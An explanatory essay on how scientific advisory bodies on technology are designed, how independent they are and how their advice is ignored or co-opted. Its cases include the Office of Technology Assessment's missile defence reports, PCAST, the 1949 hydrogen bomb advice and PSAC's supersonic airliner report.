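# Scientific advisory bodies on technology: independence, advisory-only status, and how advice is ignored or co-opted

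## What advisory bodies are and how they are set up

A scientific advisory body is a standing or temporary group of experts, mostly outsiders, that an organisation appoints to advise it. Governments, international organisations and companies use such bodies, under names like committee, panel, council, commission or task force. US federal agencies reported 1,021 advisory committees in the 2023 financial year, not all of them scientific, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024). Their subjects include stem cell research, drinking water standards, drug approvals and space exploration.

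Nearly all of these bodies are advisory-only, meaning they have no legal power to make, block or delay a decision. The usual justification is democratic. The UK Government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* asks advisers to respect ministers' mandate to make decisions based on a wide range of factors, of which science is only one.

An advisory body lacks the power of a regulator, which can license, forbid or fine, and of a governing board, which directs an organisation and answers for it. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018), which drew on interviews with 35 senior staff of the World Health Organization (WHO), also excludes governing bodies from its definition of an advisory committee. A lobby group has no legal power either, but it picks its own members and decides its position in advance.

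American law draws much the same boundary. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs most committees that advise the US executive branch. Its regulations, in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), exempt meetings with trade associations and advocacy groups that already hold views they want to share. They also exempt bodies whose work is mainly operational, and meetings where officials collect individual opinions without seeking a collective recommendation. The exemption for individual opinions leaves a sizeable gap, because an official can avoid the duties that come with a committee by inviting the same experts to a workshop and asking each of them separately.

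### The design choices

Whoever sets up an advisory body has to decide who appoints its members, who can remove them, who funds it, who staffs it, who sets its questions, what data it can see, whether it can publish, and whether anyone must respond to its advice. Each of these decisions gives the advised organisation a different kind of control over the body.

The choice of members makes some conclusions more likely than others before an advisory body first meets. In US agencies, the agency head normally chooses the members, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. Whoever appoints a member also decides the capacity in which they serve, which determines how much scrutiny they get. A "special government employee" must exercise independent judgement and file a financial disclosure. A "representative" speaks for an industry, a union or some other interest, and agencies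 do not review representatives for conflicts of interest. In 2004 GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, found that at least three agencies had a long-standing practice of appointing most or all members as representatives.

Under the eCFR rules, whoever appoints the members of an advisory body has sole discretion over the length of their terms and can remove them without stating a cause, unless a statute or founding directive provides otherwise. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would prevent such removals.

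The organisation that funds an advisory body has a less visible influence over it, because it decides how often the body meets and whether it can commission its own studies. Paying the members raises a separate problem. WHO staff told Gopinathan and colleagues that experts should be unpaid because a fee would create a conflict of interest. That seems right, but unpaid members still earn their living elsewhere, and their employers may have an interest in the advice.

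The influence of the secretariat, the staff who organise a body's work and often draft its texts, is easy to underrate. The code of practice of the Animals in Science Committee, which advises Britain's Home Office on animal research, has the secretariat draft the committee's meeting notes and reports. The same staff oversee the recruitment and reappointment of members and the chair, act as the link to the Home Office, and are responsible for assuring the committee's independence. A good secretariat can do all of this honestly, but a busy panel of part-time experts will often edit a draft in which the staff have already chosen what to leave out.

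Controlling which questions a committee considers may matter more than controlling its answers. A US advisory committee cannot meet unless a designated federal officer calls or approves the meeting. That officer attends throughout, may adjourn the meeting "in the public interest", and approves the agenda of every committee except those that advise the President. Members who are free to say what they think about the items on the agenda may therefore still never get to discuss an awkward question.

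Advisory bodies are also limited by the data they can get. FACA requires agencies to provide support services, and the regulations encourage agencies to give committees access to key decision makers, but neither gives a committee the power to demand an agency's files. If the organisation under review owns the test results for a technology, the panel can assess only what that organisation hands over.

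Publication rules vary between advisory bodies. Under the British principles, as published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), advisers should be free from political interference and free to publish and present their research, which is narrower than a right to publish the advice itself. FACA goes further, at least formally, by opening committee reports, minutes and working papers to public inspection, subject to the exemptions in freedom of information law. One WHO official told Gopinathan and colleagues that the organisation prints experts' controversial conclusions with a caveat that the opinions are the experts' alone. This lets the experts state their views while WHO avoids a dispute with its member states.

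The last choice is whether to impose a duty to respond, which requires the advised organisation to answer advice publicly, usually by a deadline and with reasons for any refusal. FACA imposes a partial duty. Within a year of a public report from a committee that advises the President, the President or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The Congressional Research Service notes that other kinds of committees have no similar statutory requirement. Unless another law requires a response, an agency can leave its own committee's report unanswered.

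### Formal and working independence

Together, these choices determine a body's formal independence, meaning the protection its rules provide over appointments, removals, funding, staffing and the questions it considers. Working independence is the freedom members have in practice to reach and publish unwelcome conclusions. Either can exist without the other. A professor whom a minister could dismiss at any time may speak bluntly because her career lies elsewhere, while a colleague with a protected term may keep quiet because the same ministry funds his laboratory.

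WHO staff similarly said that a committee needs autonomy from the institution that convenes it, the institutions that employ its members, and those that will receive its advice. Several said they had to remind experts not to act as delegates of their governments or employers. They also thought WHO's conflict-of-interest checks concentrated on money and paid too little attention to institutional loyalties. Rules on appointment or tenure do little about such loyalties, which is one reason a charter is poor evidence of how a body will behave under pressure.

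### What FACA protects

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) shows how much formal independence a statute can provide, and the limits of that independence. Congress passed it after a House committee reported in 1970 that advisory committees had multiplied without any overall policy on when and how to use them. A Senate report also warned that, without public scrutiny, private interests could use the committees to sway officials.

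The U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), the current text of the Act, bars a committee from meeting until someone has filed a charter that sets out the committee's objectives, duties, expected costs and the official to whom it reports. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", a phrase the Act does not define. Meetings are open to the public, with advance notice, and anyone may submit a statement. An agency head can close a session, for example to protect trade secrets, but must give the reasons in writing.

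GAO reported in 2020 that some committees had not met the requirements for meeting minutes. In December 2025, the General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) replaced the older regulations and cut the minimum notice for a meeting from 15 days to seven.

FACA's protection against undue influence is weaker than it looks. Advice must result from the committee's "independent judgment", without inappropriate influence from the appointing authority or any special interest. But the agency head, who is usually the appointing authority, must write the procedures to guarantee this. The regulations also state that they create no right that a committee or its members could enforce against the government.

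The Federal Advisory Committee Act has different rules for the National Academies, private bodies that also advise the US government. An agency may not use advice from an Academies committee if any federal official managed or controlled that committee. For ordinary advisory committees, the Act requires a federal officer to control the meetings. Congress evidently chose to require independence from federal control only for the Academies' committees.

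How easily an agency can close a committee depends on who created it. "Non-discretionary" committees are required by a statute or a presidential directive, while "discretionary" ones are set up by an agency head, sometimes with permission from Congress. In 2023 statutes required 58 per cent of federal committees and presidential directives 3 per cent, which left roughly 400 that agencies could close themselves. Every committee expires after two years unless a statute provides otherwise or the government renews it, so an agency can also end a discretionary committee by letting it lapse. Executive orders in 1993 and 2019 each required agencies to abolish a third of their discretionary committees. In 2025 the US health department terminated 75 of its 273 committees of all kinds, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*.

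An executive order cannot abolish a committee that Congress has required, but the committee can still stop working if it has no approved charter. The General Services Administration treats a permanent statutory committee without one as "administratively inactive", and the committee can do no business until the agency head approves a charter.

### Four fates of advice

Once the body delivers its advice, the decision maker may adopt it by acting as the body recommended. This alone does not prove influence, since the decision maker may have planned the same step anyway. The decision maker may also ignore the advice, with or without giving reasons. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. The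 assessors pursued questions in which those governments had little interest, and the governments largely ignored the result.

Third, the organisation may present the advice as something it was not. WHO, for example, often convenes experts for technical meetings whose reports are not meant to become formal WHO recommendations. After one such meeting led to a 2016 report on fiscal policies for diet, a tax on sugary drinks was nevertheless widely publicised as a WHO recommendation. This misrepresented the status of the advice, which is less serious than misreporting its content.

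Finally, an organisation may co-opt its advisers, which means bringing outsiders into an advisory structure to gain their support without giving them a share of power. This is similar to legitimising use, in which an organisation uses experts to make itself or a decision look sound, whatever they advise. One WHO official told Gopinathan and colleagues that a committee may sometimes meet "to ensure political cover for the organization" when there is little need for its technical input. Co-optation is the hardest of these outcomes for outsiders to detect, because a co-opted body can meet often and have many of its recommendations accepted.

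### Credible, relevant and fair

The best-known explanation of why sound advice so often goes unused comes from the same group of researchers, in the 2002 working paper and a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argue that information influences decisions only when its audience finds it credible, salient and legitimate. Credible information is scientifically adequate and believable. Salient information is timely and relevant to a choice the audience faces. Legitimate information comes from an unbiased process that treats differing interests fairly. All three depend on the audience's perception, so a ministry can accept a report that farmers reject.

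Two further claims make this more than a checklist. One is that each quality has a threshold, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The other is that raising one can lower another:

- Bringing officials in to shape the questions makes the advice more relevant, but it can look as if politics has biased the science.
- Walling the scientists off protects their credibility, at the risk that they answer questions nobody in government is asking.
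- Admitting more interested parties can make the process fairer and also blur its focus, or make the science look political.

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret. Its director-general later said this was to shield them from commercial and other influences, but the secrecy itself drew complaints. A review found no evidence of commercial influence on the advice, but recommended that WHO disclose members' identities and relevant interests.

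The three qualities can also increase together. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a model of a shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and federal and university scientists built the model under peer review. A local water manager and an agricultural extension agent mediated between the two groups. Cash and colleagues credit these mediators with much of the success, though they admit they found no general formula for balancing the three qualities.

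The test rests mainly on four sets of cases in water, farming, fisheries and climate forecasting, together with workshops and earlier literature. Nobody has identified the thresholds in advance, so the theory explains failures more easily than it predicts them. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, call the three concepts "hazy". *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, a study with more than seventy interviews in the urban water sector, argues that the three concepts mostly reflect scientists' views. It proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility as criteria for policy-makers.

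There is also a case that the test does not cover well. A minister may find a report believable, relevant and fairly produced, and still not want to do what it recommends. People who study or run advisory bodies disagree about what would help then, and their answers fall into four views:

- Advisers do most good when they are independent and have no power, because they can then speak candidly and leave the political choice to those who answer for it.
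- Advisers do most good when they work close to the decision maker, because trust and timely access count for more than distance.
- Advice needs legal force, such as a duty to respond or a power to delay, because decision makers will otherwise drop whatever is inconvenient.
- Advisory bodies mainly serve those who appoint them, and better design changes this less than reformers hope.

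## The case for independent advice without power

In August 1963 Edward Bartlett, a US senator, complained that congressional committees often took expert advice on a programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money if Congress approved. Four months later he complained that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) quotes both remarks. Together they make up most of the case for advisers who are independent of the programmes they assess and have no power to decide on them.

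People discount advice from anyone who stands to gain by it, and in formal models of biased advice, the listener can learn less the further the adviser's interests are from their own. An adviser who gets neither money nor authority from a decision has less reason to slant the evidence. Legal power would weaken this advantage, because power is itself something to gain. If a panel could block a weapons programme, contractors and political parties would fight over its seats, and its members might start to word their findings with the veto in mind. Ministers may also be more willing to ask for advice if they don't have to follow it.

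Bartlett's second complaint concerns values. A physicist can estimate how many warheads a missile defence would stop, but she has no special authority on how much that protection is worth, or whether it justifies the risk of an arms race. Unlike a legislator, a panel that gets this wrong can't be voted out.

### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, set out the best-known modern version of this position in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He separates four roles that a scientist can take towards a policy decision. *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a critical review of the book by Jasanoff (2008), retells Pielke's illustration, in which a visitor asks where to have dinner. A harder example is the decision Congress faced over how much of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to fund. SDI was President Reagan's 1980s programme to develop defences against Soviet nuclear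 missiles, partly with weapons in orbit.

- A pure scientist would publish research on, say, how laser beams spread over long distances, and leave Congress to make of it what it could.
- A science arbiter would answer factual questions that Congress asked, such as whether engineers could test the system's software realistically before a war. She would not say whether to build the system.
- An issue advocate would try to narrow the choice to one outcome, such as cancelling the programme, and argue for it.
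- An honest broker of policy alternatives would set out the courses open to Congress, from early deployment to a return to basic research, with the likely consequences of each.

Pielke defines the honest broker as someone who aims to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*. He accepts that a democracy needs all four roles, but he objects to "stealth issue advocates", who push a policy while claiming only to report the science.

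He thinks the temptation is greatest when people treat a conflict of values as a gap in knowledge. If people in a hall hear that a tornado is coming, they all want to survive, and better information will help them decide whether to go down to the basement. If the same people must decide whether to permit abortion, no amount of information will settle the question. SDI involved both kinds of question. A scientist who hated the arms race could present her objection as a finding about software, and a scientist who wanted the defence built could present his support as an optimistic launch schedule.

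Few people could play the honest broker alone. Pielke concedes in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that everyone has biases, that experts often disagree about what the science says, and that hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a decision. These limits favour giving the job to an organisation. The UN's climate panel is similarly restrained by its rule against prescribing policy, but the US Congress tried the idea most fully.

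### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 for early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. OTA was a permanent, advisory-only agency with its own staff, though it relied heavily on outside experts. Legislators wanted a check on the executive branch, whose specialists proposed most new technologies and then testified in favour of them.

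A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office. The board's chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him sooner. It also approved the full studies, which only a committee chair, the board or the director could initiate. A committee's senior minority member could ask for one, but the request had to go through the committee's chair.

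OTA had much better access to data than the federal advisory committees described earlier. The law required executive agencies to supply information when OTA asked for it, and a majority of the board could issue subpoenas.

*Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how OTA staff produced a report. They first sounded out congressional committees and often suggested the topic themselves. Once the board had approved a study, a small project team recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times to criticise the work. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might review a draft, but the project team decided which criticisms to accept. The director then sent the final draft to the board with a memo on the main objections and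 OTA's answers. A full report took one to two years and cost about $500,000.

The finished report gave Congress options, with the arguments for and against each, and recommended none. Jon Peha, an engineering professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explained the appeal of this approach in 2006. He wrote that the National Academies generally try to agree on what Congress should do, but many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do.

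OTA was small. Its appropriation rose from $2 million in the 1974 financial year to a peak of $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 from 1985, and contractors and temporary workers did much of the remaining work. Over its lifetime it issued about 750 assessments, background papers, case studies and other documents.

OTA gained its reputation for neutrality slowly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over. Some board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stopped choosing staff and panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, kept the agency out of party disputes as far as he could.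 Although OTA had been formally independent since 1972, it became independent in practice only after the politicians on its board stepped back.

### The missile defence reports

In 1983 OTA expected Congress to ask about SDI, so it commissioned a background paper from Ashton Carter, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later US secretary of defense. Carter (1984) explains in the preface to *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* that two senators asked for early publication. The paper came out in April 1984, a day before a Senate hearing on missile defence. Gibbons read long passages aloud at the hearing and appeared to endorse Carter's conclusion that the prospect of a successful defence using beam weapons was too remote to guide national policy.

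The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing errors. Gibbons sent the paper and the department's criticisms to three outside reviewers. They advised him to keep it in print, and he did. Warner thought all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. He also objected, with good reason, to the procedure. Background papers did not need the board's approval, and this one had cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking. Senators and journalists still cited it as OTA's official view.

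Congress kept asking the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). OTA's congressional board ordered a full assessment, which appeared in 1985, and a spending law for 1986 then required a deeper study of whether SDI could work, survive an attack and run on reliable software. The panel for that study, *SDI* (1988), had 18 members, including executives from the defence contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas and scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories. One member became chief scientist of the SDI programme while the study was under way. Prominent critics of SDI also sat on the panel, including the physicist Richard Garwin and the software engineer David Parnas.

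OTA gave Congress a classified version of its report in August 1987, but the public version did not appear until May 1988. The Defense Department refused to clear the last three chapters, which dealt with how an enemy might defeat the system. OTA published their tables of contents and main conclusions anyway, and in the preface it accused officials of stifling public debate. This is good evidence that OTA was independent in practice, but even a body that can demand secret data may need permission to publish what it learns.

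On the evidence OTA had, the first phase of the system might destroy anywhere from a few to "a modest fraction" of attacking Soviet warheads. The software worried the analysts most. They saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a real war, and they reported beside this the SDI officials' view that the software problems were manageable. The report then listed five courses for Congress:

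- accept the programme's plan to deploy in phases;
- start developing whatever would be ready soonest;
- wait until research had confirmed that the later phases would work;
- return to the smaller research programme that preceded SDI;
- return to that programme, but with new emphasis on defending America's own nuclear forces.

In Pielke's terms, OTA acted as a science arbiter on the software and as an honest broker on the five options. News coverage gave little attention to the second role. When the findings leaked in April 1988, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on SDI "pernicious and distorted".

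It is hard to tell how much the report changed. The United States never deployed the first-phase system, but Congress was already giving SDI less money than its planners wanted before the report appeared, and the Soviet Union dissolved three years after it. At a minimum, the report gave legislators who doubted the Defense Department's estimates a detailed alternative from people who did not work for the department.

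### Jasanoff's objection

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, attacked the premise behind this division of labour in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientists who advise American regulators. If elected officials are to supply the values and experts the facts, somebody must first decide which is which. Her answer, as she summarises it in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, is that the process of giving advice creates the boundary between science and policy, which does not exist beforehand. Scientists, officials and interest groups compete over where it goes, because whoever gets a question classed as "science" gains the right to answer it.

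In its missile defence report, OTA defined a "catastrophic" software failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance, and admitted that the figure was arbitrary. It defined a "significant" probability as one large enough to take seriously, which depends on how much risk the reader will tolerate. All five options kept some missile defence research going, so the report offered no option for a legislator who wanted none. These choices were not dishonest, but each required unelected advisers to judge what matters.

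In her review of Pielke, Jasanoff adds that an adviser sometimes serves the public better by narrowing the options. Her example is Britain's Warnock report of 1984, which proposed allowing research on human embryos only up to 14 days old. The country was bitterly divided but could accept that limit.

Pielke's defenders can accept much of this, since he too rejects the idea that science comes first and policy follows from it. An adviser who cannot eliminate value judgements can still disclose them, as OTA did with its 90 per cent threshold, so that others can apply a different threshold. The Warnock example also gives his side some support, because the limit became law only when Parliament voted for it in 1990. If advice always contains values, that is another reason to leave the final decision to people whom voters can remove.

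Jasanoff herself sees great merit in careful factual inquiry by expert committees, provided that their membership is balanced and fairly representative. This narrows the disagreement to who picks the panel, but on that question her objection seriously weakens the case for independent advice. The claim that people believe independent experts because those experts have nothing to gain assumes that the public can recognise them. Warner counted about four opponents of SDI for every sympathiser on the panel for OTA's 1985 assessment. A supporter of OTA could reply that most qualified physicists doubted the programme, but deciding whether that made the panel biased or well informed would require another panel, whose membership could be disputed in the same way.

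### Why Congress closed the Office

Reppert (1988), in *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, reported for the Associated Press that OTA had largely overcome conservatives' suspicions. Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and in 1995 they ended OTA's funding.

Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, said OTA had "done a good job" with "good, solid professionals", but argued that other agencies could do the same work. The House voted to transfer OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that a merger would harm that agency, and Congress paid only for OTA's orderly closure.

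Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, also complained that OTA's reports often arrived well after the decisions they were meant to inform. Some Republicans still thought OTA gave liberal policies a scientific gloss, and they remembered its criticism of the Strategic Defense Initiative. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) attributes the closure to a political grudge. The Federation of American Scientists says too few members of Congress ever used the Office.

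The lack of demand probably explains more than a grudge does, since a grudge accounts for the hostility of some Republicans but not for the shortage of defenders. OTA's rules had contributed to that shortage. Full studies mostly served committee chairs and the board, and Democrats had chaired every House committee throughout OTA's existence, so many of the Republicans who took over in 1995 had never been its clients. The evenly split board gave little protection either, because the House did not appoint its members to the board that year.

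In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the main scholarly study of OTA, the political scientist Bruce Bimber explains the agency's neutrality as a strategy for survival. Experts who work for a president answer to one person and can gain by being loyal. OTA had to satisfy two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees, any of which might turn against it for helping the others. Taking no side was the safest course, so Bimber argues that OTA's neutrality owed more to how Congress divides power than to the character of its staff.

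The strategy worked for two decades, but it left OTA with few committed allies. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes Bimber's observation that OTA's contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". Congress needs the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates to write a budget, and members' staff call the Congressional Research Service every day, but no step in making a law depended on an OTA report.

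Neutrality alone cannot explain why Congress closed OTA, since those agencies were also non-partisan and Congress kept them. The difference was that legislators could do without OTA's work. OTA's history supports the claim that experts without power can earn trust across parties and withstand pressure from a powerful department, but it counts against the further assumption that enough people will use trusted advice for the adviser to survive.

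### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the Office by voting money for it and appointing a board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final spending act left it out. The National Academy of Public Administration studied the question for Congress that year but did not evaluate a revival. One of its panel members pointed out that for nearly 25 years Congress had chosen not to revive the Office.

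Meanwhile Congress had been moving the work to GAO, its auditing agency, beginning with a $500,000 pilot in 2002 on using biometrics at the border. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019. By March 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and it had given more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. OTA produced more full reports, completing 15 to 20 a year in the 1980s, but GAO's short explainers and consultations partly address the old complaint that reports came too late. GAO's assessments still offer policy options, as OTA's did.

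Being part of a larger agency, GAO, has not freed the technology team from depending on Congress's goodwill. The National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress’s Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake* reported that a House bill proposed $415.4 million for the whole of GAO in the 2026 financial year, about half of the previous year's $812 million. GAO officials were especially worried about the technology work, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. The cut did not happen, and GAO has asked for $860 million for 2027, which it describes as 5.9 per cent more than Congress provided for 2026. A bill of July 2026, the *Tech FUTURES Act*, would write the technology team into law for the first time.

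On 29 October 2026, five members of the House, four Democrats and one Republican, introduced a bill to rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. Quick answers should attract more members than an 18-month study did. Borrowing staff is harder to justify, because an engineer who will soon return to a technology company has more to gain from the advice than OTA's permanent analysts had. The bill specifies no funding, and similar bills in earlier Congresses failed.

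## The case for advisers close to the decision maker

The Office of Technology Assessment kept its distance from every faction in Congress and had too few defenders when it needed them, as those who want advisers close to the decision maker would have predicted. An outside body often learns about a decision after officials have committed money and reputation to it, so its report comes too late to be useful. An adviser who talks to the president's staff every week knows which questions are still open and when somebody needs an answer.

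Privacy matters as much as timing. A president can admit to a small private group, but probably not in front of an audience, that he doesn't understand a weapon or that he might cancel a programme his own party likes. His advisers can tell him that a plan is bad while he can still drop it without embarrassment, and they can ask him a month later what happened to their advice.

The best evidence for this view comes from *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a study of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) from 1990 to 2023, based on archives and 19 interviews with former members. PCAST consists of outside scientists, engineers and executives whom the president appoints. It is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), but its working groups meet in private, and the council can "socialize" its recommendations by trying them out on officials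 before publishing them.

President Obama's council was unusually close to him. All 46 of its meetings included a closed session, and Obama often attended. It produced 36 reports and letters with 440 recommendations, more than any other recent council. Early on, Obama chose pandemics and vaccine development as priorities from a list the members had prepared. According to the study, the resulting report on the 2009 influenza pandemic led to the creation in 2015 of a White House directorate for global health security, and a report on hearing aids led to the rule change that let Americans buy them over the counter.

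Councils with less access generally did less. President Clinton rarely met his, and some members became inactive. President Trump never met the council of his first term, which issued three reports in two years. But Obama's council also had more money than the others. A president who attends meetings probably wanted the advice already, so the comparison can't separate the effect of access from the effect of the president's interest. A harder test of access comes when advisers who have it tell the government something it does not want to hear.

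### The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, and gave it a General Advisory Committee of nine experts appointed by the president. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission asked the committee whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

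The committee met on 29 and 30 October. Its members had more access than most advisers get, and consulted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department's counsellor, the Commission's intelligence staff and the commissioners.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) called for urgent studies of how to produce more fissile material and for more work on tactical atomic weapons, so it did not object to nuclear weapons in general. The design for the Super relied on a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, almost certainly with the help of tritium, a much scarcer form. Only a full test could show whether a given model worked, but the members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once ignition was solved, only the difficulty of delivery would limit the bomb's power, because its builders could keep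 adding deuterium.

None of the eight members present wanted a high-priority programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex calling for an unqualified commitment not to build a bomb that "might become a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response to a proposed joint pledge. Both groups thought existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviets built the Super anyway. The committee also asked the government to declassify enough information to explain its policy to the public.

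Three of the five commissioners opposed going ahead. In its memorandum, which appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Commission conceded that the problem could not be "finally resolved within the Commission", and it put the committee's advice in an appendix. Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and senior members of Congress pressed for the bomb. President Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, they said yes, and he announced that day that the work would continue.

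This case can fairly be read as support for placing advisers close to the decision maker, since the committee was close to the Commission but not to Truman, who heard its views second-hand. But better access might not have changed the result. Lilienthal, who agreed with the committee, was in the room with Truman and still failed to persuade him. The committee was also asking Truman to accept a risk that he would have to answer for if the Soviets got the bomb first.

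Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. But its forecast of Soviet progress was too hopeful. The majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade. The Soviets tested their first thermonuclear device in August 1953, less than a year after the Americans.

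By then Strauss was chairman of the Commission. In December 1953 it suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past associations with communists. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed parts of his cross-examination the following spring. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the commissioners that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Roger Robb, the lawyer presenting the case against him, then read a sentence from the majority annex: "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." Robb asked whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme, and Oppenheimer conceded that they had opposed the programme itself.

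Robb also attacked Oppenheimer's statement that the committee had shown "surprising unanimity". The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe during the meeting, but had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Its majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners upheld the refusal by four votes to one, but based their decision on his character and associations. That difference gave advisers elsewhere little reason to feel reassured. The committee had written in secret for people it trusted, and secrecy protected its members only while such people were in charge.

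### The President's Science Advisory Committee

Scientists continued to give advice in private after the Oppenheimer case. Truman had set up a small science committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization in 1951, and Rabi later chaired it. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower responded by moving the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and appointing James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser.

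The best examples of close advice working come from the next few years. PSAC helped persuade Eisenhower to put space exploration under a civilian agency, NASA. It also gave him a technical case for negotiating a ban on nuclear tests when the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were hostile to the idea. In 1963, under President Kennedy, it published a report on pesticides that supported many of the biologist Rachel Carson's warnings. PSAC had funding as well as access to the president. *Public advocates, private advisors* puts its yearly budget at more than $10 million after adjusting for inflation, compared with an average of about $600,000 for PCAST before a funding change under Obama.

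The trouble came over two expensive programmes that presidents wanted to keep. The first was a supersonic airliner. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, says Kennedy approved it in June 1963. Pan American had just taken options on six Concordes, the British and French supersonic aircraft, and a committee of administration officials under Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended building an American competitor. Kennedy announced the project within days.

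In 1969 President Nixon had a panel under Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and PSAC member, review the supersonic transport programme. The panel advised the government to stop funding it. Nixon continued the programme and kept the report secret. Henry Reuss, a member of the House who opposed the aircraft, took an interest in the report's contents. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote that it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was "highly critical". In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel conclude that DuBridge evidently meant to deceive Reuss. In 1949 DuBridge was one of six people who signed the majority annex against the hydrogen bomb. Twenty years later he worked full-time for the president, and part of his job was to defend the president's programme.

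Garwin instead testified against the aircraft in Congress, using public information and keeping the contents of his report to himself. He argued that a single supersonic airliner would make as much noise on take-off as 50 jumbo jets. Nixon lobbied hard to save the programme, and Time's *How the SST Died* describes him telephoning one wavering Republican senator and sending another a "Dear Margaret" letter. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. Garwin's report became public only after a lawsuit.

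The other dispute was about missile defence. PSAC's panels had studied it for years and doubted it would work, because an attacker could cheaply confuse the defending radars, for instance with decoys. President Johnson nevertheless approved a limited system in 1967. Garwin and the physicist Hans Bethe set out the objections in Scientific American in March 1968. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin later described the article as a public summary of the panels' work. Several former government science advisers then testified against Nixon's version of the system, which survived in the Senate by one vote in 1969.

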